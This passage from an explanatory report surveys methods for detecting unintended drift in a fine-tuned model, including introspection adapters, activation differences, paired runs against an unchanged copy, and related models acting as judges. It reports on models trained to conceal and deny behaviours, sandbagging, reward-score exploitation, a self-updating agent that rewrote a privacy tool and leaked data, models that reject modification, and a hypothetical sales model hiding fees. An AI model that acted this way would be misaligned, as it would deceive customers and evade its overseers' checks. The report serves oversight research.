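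A second possibility is that self-reports show large, broad changes but not changes specific to one model. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's account of itself mostly reflects what it learned from text about AI assistants. Vaugrante and colleagues mention a hypothesis that emergent misalignment brings out a general "evil persona". Together, these ideas imply that a model describes the type of AI it takes itself to be. Training that changes this type would change the description a great deal, but training that changes a single habit, such as teaching the retailer's model not to mention a cancellation fee, would not.

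*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to follow a narrow constraint on the ingredients it included in dishes. The model followed the constraint 4% of the time before training and 90% afterwards. When asked to list its constraints, it scored 0.48 out of 5 before training, when it had none to report, and 0.16 afterwards. So a very large change in behaviour did not show up in the list, and the breadth of a change seems to matter more than its size. But the failure was specific to listing constraints on request. The model's self-reports predicted what it would avoid more accurately than a probe of its internal activity did. The retailer should therefore ask about particular cases as well as asking what has changed.

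Some evidence goes against the idea that changing a narrow habit leaves a model's self-report unchanged. Vaugrante and colleagues cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could later say that their code was insecure. But training on insecure code also makes models broadly misaligned, so the models may have been reporting more than a habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained adapters to make fine-tuned models describe their hidden behaviours.

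The idea also doesn't fit every result for broad changes. The mini code model became broadly harmful, but its self-rating rose only about as much as that of the nano code model, whose replies were much less harmful. Kaplan's models trained on harmful medical advice also don't fit, because their answers after reasoning barely changed unless nearly all the advice they were trained on was harmful.

Self-descriptions can also shift without any demonstrated change in behaviour. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on statements about their identity that included no preferences or goals. Some of the models then rejected modifications to themselves and approved copying themselves more often. These tendencies appeared only in answers to questions that offered a choice of actions. If the retailer's weekly data included many lines of the model describing itself to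 customers, its answers could drift for that reason alone.

The most useful missing experiment would combine the two studies by asking each of Vaugrante and colleagues' 15 models to rate AI agents in general as well as itself. If the misaligned models rated AI agents in general as harshly as themselves, their self-ratings would reflect a more negative view of AI, or a habit of giving wrong answers, rather than knowledge of their own conduct. If only the self-ratings rose, that would be good evidence that a model can notice a broad change in itself. Repeating the test with weaker training would show how small a change still shows up in the self-ratings.

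The retailer can easily add the same control to its log in January by asking every question twice, once about "you" and once about AI agents in general. If December's answers about "you" stay at zero but its answers about AI agents rise from 15% to 30%, the model may now treat misleading customers as more normal, and the retailer should read some transcripts. If both sets of answers stay the same, the retailer knows only that the model's general description of AI assistants hasn't changed, and that description could leave out a habit the model learned from its own sales conversations.

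## Experiments that set the original and the updated model side by side

Blandfort and Pawar found that untrained self-reports contain little that is specific to the model giving them. A retailer that has kept the original doesn't have to rely on them. It can fine-tune copies of the original in known ways and use them to train an adapter that makes the updated model describe what it has learned. It can also compare the two models' internal activity, or give both the same tasks and judge the results. Researchers published five tests of such methods between October 2025 and September 2026.

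### Training a model to describe what it has learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of the open model Llama-3.3-70B, each to learn a behaviour chosen in advance. One copy added new errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. The researchers then trained one more adapter, the introspection adapter, across all the copies. At each step they attached it to several copies, asked general questions such as whether the model had any unusual habits, and adjusted only the new adapter so that each copy would describe its own behaviour. The questions didn't name the behaviour, so the adapter had to draw on whatever fine-tuning had changed in each copy.

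In a second stage, the researchers tried to reduce invented answers. They collected the adapter's descriptions of models held back from the first stage, and another model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concealed behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly furthering one country's interests, that were also trained to deny those behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model using one extra tool, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. This scoring is generous, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer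 can't tell which of the ten guesses to believe.

In two other tests, the adapter revealed what a model did but not why or how. The first used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in an automated scoring system and to hide this. The model admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was pursuing high scores. The second test used nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A list of five guesses drawn from the adapter's reports included the right behaviour 58% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. The retailer might similarly learn that its model leaves out cancellation fees without learning that the model now prioritizes sales over honesty.

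The information seems to be in the model already. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, and Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one. Larger models also gained more from the adapter. On held-out behaviours of the kinds used in training, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 38% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed under 10% at every size.

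### Invented reports and inherited faults

When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models with none of the behaviours in its training data, the models still tended to claim such behaviours, and the original model did so especially often. In one test, two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed, claimed some form of sandbagging in 33% of replies with the adapter. Other misaligned models that did not sandbag made such claims in 16% of replies. If one model in five sandbagged, a single claim like this would raise the chance that a given model did so from 20% to only 34%.

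The retailer can filter some of this out by attaching the adapter to the original January model, recording its claims, and giving less weight to the same claims from December's model. This helps only if the adapter leads both models to invent the same things.

An introspection adapter can sometimes reveal a fault that the original model already had, which comparing the two models' answers can't do. Shenoy and colleagues took two models that each had a hidden behaviour, treated each as the original, and trained an adapter on copies of it without teaching the adapter to report that behaviour. With the adapter, the two models described their hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 0% when asked directly without it. When the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, the rates were 22% and 26%. Someone using an adapter might therefore get an occasional true report of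 a fault the model had from the start, but would have to distinguish it from the false ones.

### An adapter built for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the released introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five described the behaviour. The adapter scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and 0% on one that switched to French in response to a trigger. Retraining the first behaviour with different adapter settings cut the score to 10%. On the two models where the introspection adapter failed almost completely, at least 99% of the answers named a wrong behaviour.

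They propose training a separate adapter for each model, using the data on which that model was fine-tuned:

1. Run the updated model on up to 500 prompts from its training data and an equal number of neutral prompts. Record its internal activity just before it replies, and subtract the neutral average from the training average. The result is a direction that represents the learned behaviour.
2. Train an adapter that keeps the model's activity partly aligned with this direction while it answers general questions about itself.
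3. Penalise the adapter when the model starts performing the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when it should be saying that it uses French.

The third step needs another direction, which the researchers get by running 168 pairs of texts through the original model. Each pair has one text that describes a style in plain English and one written in that style.

This task-specific adapter averaged 66% across the eight models and scored above 10% on each, while the introspection adapter averaged 39%. The task-specific adapter named a wrong behaviour in 29% of its answers, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. The improvement shrank when independent raters relabelled a sample, but the introspection adapter still invented behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the task-specific one.

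The retailer would have difficulty using this method to catch drift early, and might not learn for months that its model had begun to mislead customers. Kutsyk and Zieliński measured how reliably the trigger made a model switch to French at five points in its training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapter scored at most 8% when reliability was 0.26 or lower, and above 50% when it was 0.70 or higher. Because the training data was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned.

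The method also assumes that fine-tuning used example answers, whereas the retailer trains on rewards. The reports describe a behaviour more accurately than the conditions that trigger it. A model could correctly report that it switched to French but wrongly give a user's Spanish greeting as the trigger. The retailer's model might report that it hides fees but name the wrong customers.

One of the seven models shows why the original is still worth keeping. The researchers had trained it only to answer with former German cities, but it began to bring up German nationalism, and its activity carried German themes even on neutral prompts. Subtracting its own average activity on neutral prompts therefore removed part of the signal, so Kutsyk and Zieliński had to use the average from the original model, which had not learned the theme. Any method that compares an updated model only with itself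 will have the same problem when drift has spread to everything the model does.

### Side effects that nobody implanted

Both adapters above are mainly for finding behaviours that researchers implanted on purpose. Drift is unintended, so in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B for a wide range of tasks and shared on Hugging Face.

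The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The researchers then labeled each category by the change in its average score. A change smaller than 0.08 counted as "largely unchanged", one of 0.60 or more as "substantially riskier" or "substantially safer", and anything in between as "slightly" riskier or safer. Finally, they trained adapters to make the models report these labels.

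They also changed the adapter's design. In each layer, a fine-tuned model of this kind computes *h* + Δ*h*, where *h* is the output of the original weights and Δ*h* is what the fine-tuning adapter adds. A standard introspection adapter adds a third term that it works out from the layer's input, so it never receives Δ*h* as a separate quantity. The delta-aware adapter takes both parts and computes

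*h* + *B*[*A*₁*h* ; *A*₂Δ*h*],

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ compress the two parts (after rescaling), the brackets join the results end to end, and *B* expands them back to the layer's size. Training adjusts *A*₁, *A*₂ and *B*. Keeping the parts separate mattered. On Qwen, with models and categories that were both new, the score for the five labels fell from 32.5 to 17.5 when the researchers fed in the sum of *h* and Δ*h* instead.

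The adapters were trained on about 80% of the models and nine of the categories. Each figure below is the average of eight scores out of 100. The scores are accuracy and a measure that weights all labels equally, each calculated for three labels (safer, unchanged, riskier) and for all five, on both model families. The probe takes the same models' internal activity as input.

| Tested on | No adapter | Always the commonest label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
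|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 12.9 | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 14.6 | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 14.9 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which scored about 25. The simpler probe beat the delta-aware adapter in the second row, and the adapter had a clear lead only in the last row. The last row is an average that makes the adapter look better than it should, because its result for Gemma was weak. On whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, the adapter was right 51.9% of the time for Gemma, and always giving the most common label would have been right 51.0% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 56.3% and 48.4%.

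Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a paragraph about the change. In this test, both adapters did much better than the unaided models, and the delta-aware one did best in every comparison. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the reference reports and graded the adapters' reports against them, so the adapters may have scored higher partly because they describe things the way Luna does.

The last row applies to the retailer, because "keeps quiet about a fee" isn't among the 13 categories. Since the retailer has the original, it can more reliably check for this by running both models on the same prompts, as Yoshida and colleagues did to get their labels. An adapter makes more sense as a quick first check when there are many versions to test, such as the retailer's fifty-two weekly checkpoints.

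The experiment covered only models whose fine-tuning was stored in an add-on, which keeps *h* and Δ*h* separate. If the retailer retrains all the weights, it needs the original model to separate them. For a layer with original weights *W*₀ and updated weights *W*, the output *Wx* equals *W*₀*x* + (*W* − *W*₀)*x*, so the retailer can subtract the original weights from the updated ones and use the difference to compute Δ*h*. The experiment did not test whether the adapter would work as well on fully retrained models.

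### Whether a correct report comes from inside the model

A model's description of itself could be correct without depending on its internal state. For instance, an adapter could learn that models with a sales-like tone usually oversell and make every such model report that it oversells. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this causal bypass. It trains models to report features of their own internal activity, then tests them on unseen text. In a second test, the researchers switch a feature on or off at a particular word and check whether the report changes. The paper counts a report as faithful only if the model does well on both tests.

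In a related check, Yoshida and colleagues took ten pairs of models, one safer and one riskier in the same category, and copied parts of one model's activity into the other as it answered. Copying the fine-tuning adapter's output moved the answer towards the other model's more strongly in the delta-aware design than in the standard design, where it sometimes moved the answer the wrong way. But copying the original weights' output in the late layers had the largest effect in both designs. Fine-tuning in earlier layers can change that output, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning had no effect on the reports, but it makes the route of any effect hard to trace.

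Attaching any of these adapters also changes the model that the retailer wants to learn about, which is a version of the fixed-point problem. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* cites work in which a model trained on labels from the original model's signals ended up reporting its own altered signals. To avoid this, the paper tests a design that switches the adapter off while the model reads the text and on again for the questions.

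### Reading the difference in internal activity

The retailer can avoid self-reports by comparing how the two models process the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded activity in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over the texts.

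The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. They translated it into the words most closely associated with it, and they added an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered ordinary requests. Earlier researchers had given one of the models a liking for cats by training it only on number sequences. For that model, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista, the model with the amplified difference started writing about cat coffee.

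To measure how much this revealed, the researchers used 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and the rest were broadly misaligned, had a hidden preference or were playing a word-guessing game. An AI agent, GPT-5, received the two readings and tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent could only send prompts to the two models. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the agent had the broad idea, and 4 or more meant it also had specific details.

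| What the agent had | Got the broad idea | Got specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts, no readings | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn against expecting this from realistic training. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can do better by representing that theme all the time, even on unrelated text. When they replaced a fine-tuned model's activity along the difference with the original's, the model got worse on its training data, but two of the three models tested got better on ordinary text.

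In small models that had learned false facts, diluting the training data with one ordinary web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than the one given for the broad idea. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace, and training on a wider domain left a partial one. The warning applies to adapters too, if they learn to recognise the same exaggerated traces. Shenoy and colleagues tried to guard against this by mixing ordinary chat data into some of their training sets.

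The retailer's year of conversations falls between narrow training and general chat training. Every conversation involves the same shop, so the difference would probably point to shopping, which the retailer already knows about. Hiding fees is the kind of detail that the agents usually missed. The retailer could do better by subtracting the activity of the control copy, trained with a reward that ignores sales, instead of the original's. This would cancel much of the shopping theme and leave the effect of the sales reward, if that effect is large enough to read.

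### Running an unchanged copy on the same tasks

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how original and updated agents behave. The agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user and have access to the user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Their weights stay fixed, but they can rewrite their standing instructions, their procedures for handling memories or their tools in response to feedback. In each of 48 sequences, an agent does five ordinary tasks, during which it can update itself, and then takes five safety tests with updating switched off. An unchanged copy takes the same tests. A judge looks for harms such as disclosing private information or acting without permission.

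The updated agents completed 47% of the test tasks, compared with 36% for the unchanged copies. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), while the unchanged copies failed none. One agent had rewritten a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only when the agent requested it.

The unchanged agent failed none of the final tests because of how Das and colleagues chose them. They began with candidates that the unchanged agent had passed, then revised each test up to five times, looking for a version that it passed and the updated agent failed. They say the resulting cases aren't necessarily representative. A fairer comparison includes every version they tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 of 3,435 (24%).

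That gap of 8 percentage points is too large to be chance. In 514 attempts only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for the difference. This standard error is too small because versions of the same test resemble each other, but it would still be only about 1.7 points if each test's versions, nearly five on average, counted as a single observation. The gap might be smaller on tasks that nobody had tuned, because the search rewrote these tests to make the updated agent fail and the unchanged one pass.

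A comparison with the original leaves out failures that both agents share. In the same figures, both agents failed in 591 attempts, so more than half of the updated agents' failures also occurred in the unchanged copies.

An unchanged copy helps to establish cause, which logged answers can't do. Both agents use the same model and take the same test, so apart from chance, they differ only in the self-updates. A judge also had to link each failure in the final tests to an earlier update. But this evidence ties a failure only to the updates as a whole. To trace it to one note or tool, the researchers would need an agent that differed only in that item. If an agent stores what it learns in files, a developer can make such a version by restoring the old files one at a time.

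Another weakness is that Kimi K2.5 did all the judging and was also the model behind a third of the agents. Its agents had the highest failure rate, at 61%, against 41% for Grok 4.3 and 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so there is no sign that it judged them leniently. It could still have missed kinds of failure that it doesn't classify as harmful.

Das and colleagues also monitored the agents' written reasoning. A monitor for Kimi's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those from changed tools, where the reasoning could look harmless while the tool did the damage. A test of the agent's actions catches both kinds of failure.

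### What the retailer would have to keep

The methods depend on the original to different degrees. The task-specific adapter needs it least.

| Method | What it uses from the original | What else it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Weights, to make the training copies | Hundreds of copies with known behaviours | Motives, and behaviours unlike those in the copies |
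| Delta-aware adapter | Weights, kept apart from the change in every layer | Many fine-tuned models scored against their originals | Kinds of change outside its training categories |
| Task-specific adapter | One direction and sometimes a neutral average | The updated model's training data | Habits that are still forming, and what triggers them |
| Activation differences | Activity on the same text | Ordinary web text | Changes from broad or mixed training |
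| Paired runs | A working copy of the unchanged agent | Realistic tests and an outside judge | Faults that both copies share, and anything the tests don't provoke |

The first four methods need access to a model's weights, so a retailer that rents a closed model can't use them. If its agent learns through notes and tools, the retailer can still do paired runs by saving a copy of those files in January. It would also need the developer to keep January's version of the model available, because running a new model with the old notes would mix two changes in one comparison.

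## Experiments in which one model judges a close relative

If the retailer runs January's model as an interviewer in December, the judge is the direct ancestor of the model it judges. It will usually also be the weaker of the two, since developers keep training a model to improve it. No published experiment appears to test that exact pair, but several measure how models judge others from their own family. Almost all of them use exam questions, planted errors or image captions, because people can check those answers. None tests whether a judge notices a change in a relative's values.

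The results may carry over only partly to the retailer's case. A judge often marks a factual answer wrongly because it lacks the fact. The original may be able to decide whether a reply misleads a customer without any new facts, by applying its January standard, as the retailer wants. But if the original approves of something it shouldn't, it will pass an updated model with the same fault, just as it would if they shared a factual mistake.

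### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so random guesses would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guesses would match 13% of the time and the models matched 42%.

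Related models agreed more often. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with another 7.6. On Helm, one of Meta's vision models and the language model it appears to build on gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. That pair is probably the closest to an original model and its updated version. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, regardless of developer. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

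Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. A judge of this kind overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. Simple counting explains why. The judge wrongly passes an answer when both models make the same mistake, and wrongly fails one when only the other model is right, so

judged score − true score = (both wrong, same answer) − (only the judged model right).

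The table applies this to an original model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The numbers are invented, but the two models share nearly all their wrong answers, as the two Meta models did.

| | Updated model improved | Updated model got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 63 |
| Only the original right | 2 | 7 |
| Only the updated model right | 12 | 2 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 17 | 27 |
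| Both wrong, different answers | 1 | 1 |
| Updated model's true score | 80 | 65 |
| Original's score for it | 85 | 90 |

The original gives a higher score to the model that got worse because it is counting the answers that match its own, and ten of that model's answers differ from the original's, compared with fifteen of the other's. The count is a fair measure of how much each model changed, but not of whether it improved. An interviewer that reads the updated model's reasons could do better than a fixed answer key, because a good explanation may persuade it that its own answer was wrong, although a bad explanation may persuade it too.

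### Measuring how alike two models are

Raw agreement is a poor measure of likeness, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

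κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp).

Here *c*obs is the observed agreement. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average the sums over all questions. The expected agreement, *c*exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has *k* options, and the models give the right one average probabilities of *a* and *b*, then

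*c*exp = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1).

With four options and *a* = *b* = 0.7, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test nine judges on 39 models. The models wrote free-text answers to exam questions, and each judge marked them right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because capable models tend to resemble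 a capable judge and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally lower for the larger judges. The results don't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. If that trend has continued since 2025, a judge from another company is less independent than it used to be, though probably still more independent than the retailer's own original model.

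### Finding faults in a relative's work

An interviewer has to read a long reply and notice what is missing from it, which is harder than marking an exam answer. Song (2026) tested something closer to this job in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had five errors planted in each. Opus then reviewed them, sometimes in a fresh session with no memory of writing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models also reviewed them.

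When two sessions of the same model reviewed the same piece, 52% to 62% of their combined findings were found by both. For Opus and a different model, the overlap was 37% to 46%. One fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together caught 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two Opus reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete records, the mixed pair caught 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two Opus reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models.

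Even these two developers' models tended to miss the same errors. In the reviews behind the figure of 85, Opus missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. The two models missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 (94 × 86/150) if their misses were unrelated.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three outside models, did no better overall than Opus reviewing its own work in the same conversation, so an original that is much weaker than its successor may add little as a reviewer. Song's figures need some caution, because the Opus records contain no raw output and Song discarded one run after most of its findings also turned up in the script that had saved them. A program also matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords. In one run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors it found.

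Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked whether a model can recognise a repair it could not have made itself. They took answers to hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and planted one error in each. A model then tried to improve each answer twice, once with a user's feedback and once without. They kept only the cases in which the version with feedback fixed the error and the other did not, so a good judge should always prefer the version with feedback.

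Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs written by the much smaller Qwen3-8B. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72% of the time when it needed the feedback. Qwen3-8B was right on 68% of its own pairs, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 81% of them. But on Flash's own pairs, Flash and Pro were each right only about 54% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models share limits. Some errors may also be hard for any model, and testing an equally strong judge from another family would help distinguish the two explanations.

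By this reasoning, an original that wouldn't have mentioned the cancellation fee itself is less likely to detect that its successor left it out. When the judge compared an intact answer with a nearly identical copy containing a planted error, it preferred the intact one about 97% to 99% of the time. The retailer could therefore take one of December's replies, add a sentence naming the fee, and ask the original which version is better. This would test whether the original prefers replies that name the fee, separately from whether it detects the omission in a long conversation.

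Checking by a related model helps a little. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority, and that a second check by a model from its own family raised this to 74%. With GPT-4o as the checker, results were better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue tested.

### Preference for familiar text

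A judge may also prefer a reply because it resembles what the judge would have written. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked language models to compare their own text with another model's, and reported that the models favoured their own. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, object that a model may choose its own text because that text is better. They had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score the captions. They then adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how highly the judges as a group rated each writer. All 12 models still favoured their own captions.

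One of these models, LLaVA-1.5, judged its own successors. It scored LLaVA-NeXT's captions 1.4 standard deviations above the average judge's score for them, and LLaVA-OneVision's captions 1.3 above. LLaVA-NeXT reuses one of LLaVA-1.5's components and some of its training data. This is the nearest published case to a frozen original scoring its descendants, but it rests on two pairs of models and a task with no moral content. LLaVA-1.5 also gave some very low scores, including one for an unrelated model that was 3.25 standard deviations below the average.

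Preference extends to the wider family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families choose between pairs of replies, and no model judged its own. They describe the support that judge family *j* gives to replies from family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*),

where *b* is how well that family's replies do with all judges and γ is the extra support from this judge. An obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare a Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families. With four families that equals 4/3 × (*b* + γ), which mixes up favouritism and quality, and it made Qwen look 16 points biased and Yi not biased at all. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support for Qwen. That equals 4/3 × γ, so quality drops out. By this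 measure, Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points extra, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each word fragment about twice the probability on average. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect. The order of the replies mattered even more. Judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the researchers swapped the two replies, so the retailer should show the original model each pair in both orders.

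Other studies find less favouritism, or none. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges scored their own families higher, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it marked older Claude models, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its relative 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges did not consistently favour their own families. The retailer can't assume that its original model is biased in a particular direction, or at all.

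The bias could mislead the retailer in either direction. If the original judges only December's replies, a bias toward its family's style could make them look better than they are. If it compares them with January's replies, which it wrote, a bias toward its own text could make December's look worse and cause a false alarm. An unrelated model can judge the same pairs as a check. The retailer can also have the original compare January's replies with those of the control copy trained without the sales reward. If the original rates the control copy's replies as low as December's, the low ratings probably reflect style, or something that the sales reward didn't cause.

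### A judge that is out of date

The frozen original has no information about events after its training data ended, but it may answer questions about them anyway. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their training and found that they declined to answer between 13% (Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the questions. For example, a model whose data ended before March 2025 might say that the boxer George Foreman is still alive when asked when he died.

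Such a judge could reject something new as false. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other companies raised 1,995 false alarms, and a keyword search attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. Song did not check this classification by hand, and the gaps may reflect different training data as much as the reviewers' age.

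The judge could also accept an outdated answer. *CLEV* (2025) describes a judge marking an answer about the last game between two American football teams. The judge accepted a date in January 2023, although its reference answer gave the correct date in November 2024, and it wrote that the two dates matched. This is a single example, and nobody seems to have measured how often a frozen original makes either mistake about its successor.

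Suppose the retailer introduced a loyalty discount in June. December's model correctly offers it to a customer, but the original model predates the discount and wrongly flags the offer as invented. The retailer can add a dated list of such changes to the interviewer's instructions and run the interview again. Only the verdicts about the discount should change. The list should come from the retailer, because a drifted model that supplied its own list could justify almost anything as a rule change. Given what happened with the football dates, someone should also check a few verdicts to see whether the original used the list.

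### When the judge's verdicts shape training

In *Consent-Based RL*, the original model decides what the updated model learns from, whereas an interviewer only reports. Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a model learns from its judge in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

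In one set of runs, Yue and Vance used Qwen3.5-9B as a strict judge that accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the right capital of the Roman Republic, which was too low. Llama correctly named the capital of a former state in twelve of the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before. It hadn't forgotten them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". With a more lenient version of the judge's verdicts, changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

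The models also became stricter than their judge. At the strict setting, Llama refused most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. This loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. Adding judges didn't help, because a majority vote of five rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers. By contrast, a judge's knowledge of single answers hardly spread to new questions. Even judges that were given the right answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on those questions.

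This is a reason to be careful about letting the original model choose the retailer's training data. If it wrongly rejected a few good replies about refunds after a bereavement, the updated model might stop answering such questions, while the share of questions it answered overall barely changed. The retailer would see this in logged answers if the log covered these questions and the retailer compared each topic separately.

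A model may also learn little from a close relative. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers labelled by weaker ones. The strong models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. An original and its updated version are about as similar as two models can be. However, these experiments all used knowledge tests and standard language tasks, and nobody has shown that a judge's doubts about a kind of conduct spread to another model in the same way.

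### Traits that pass through unrelated text

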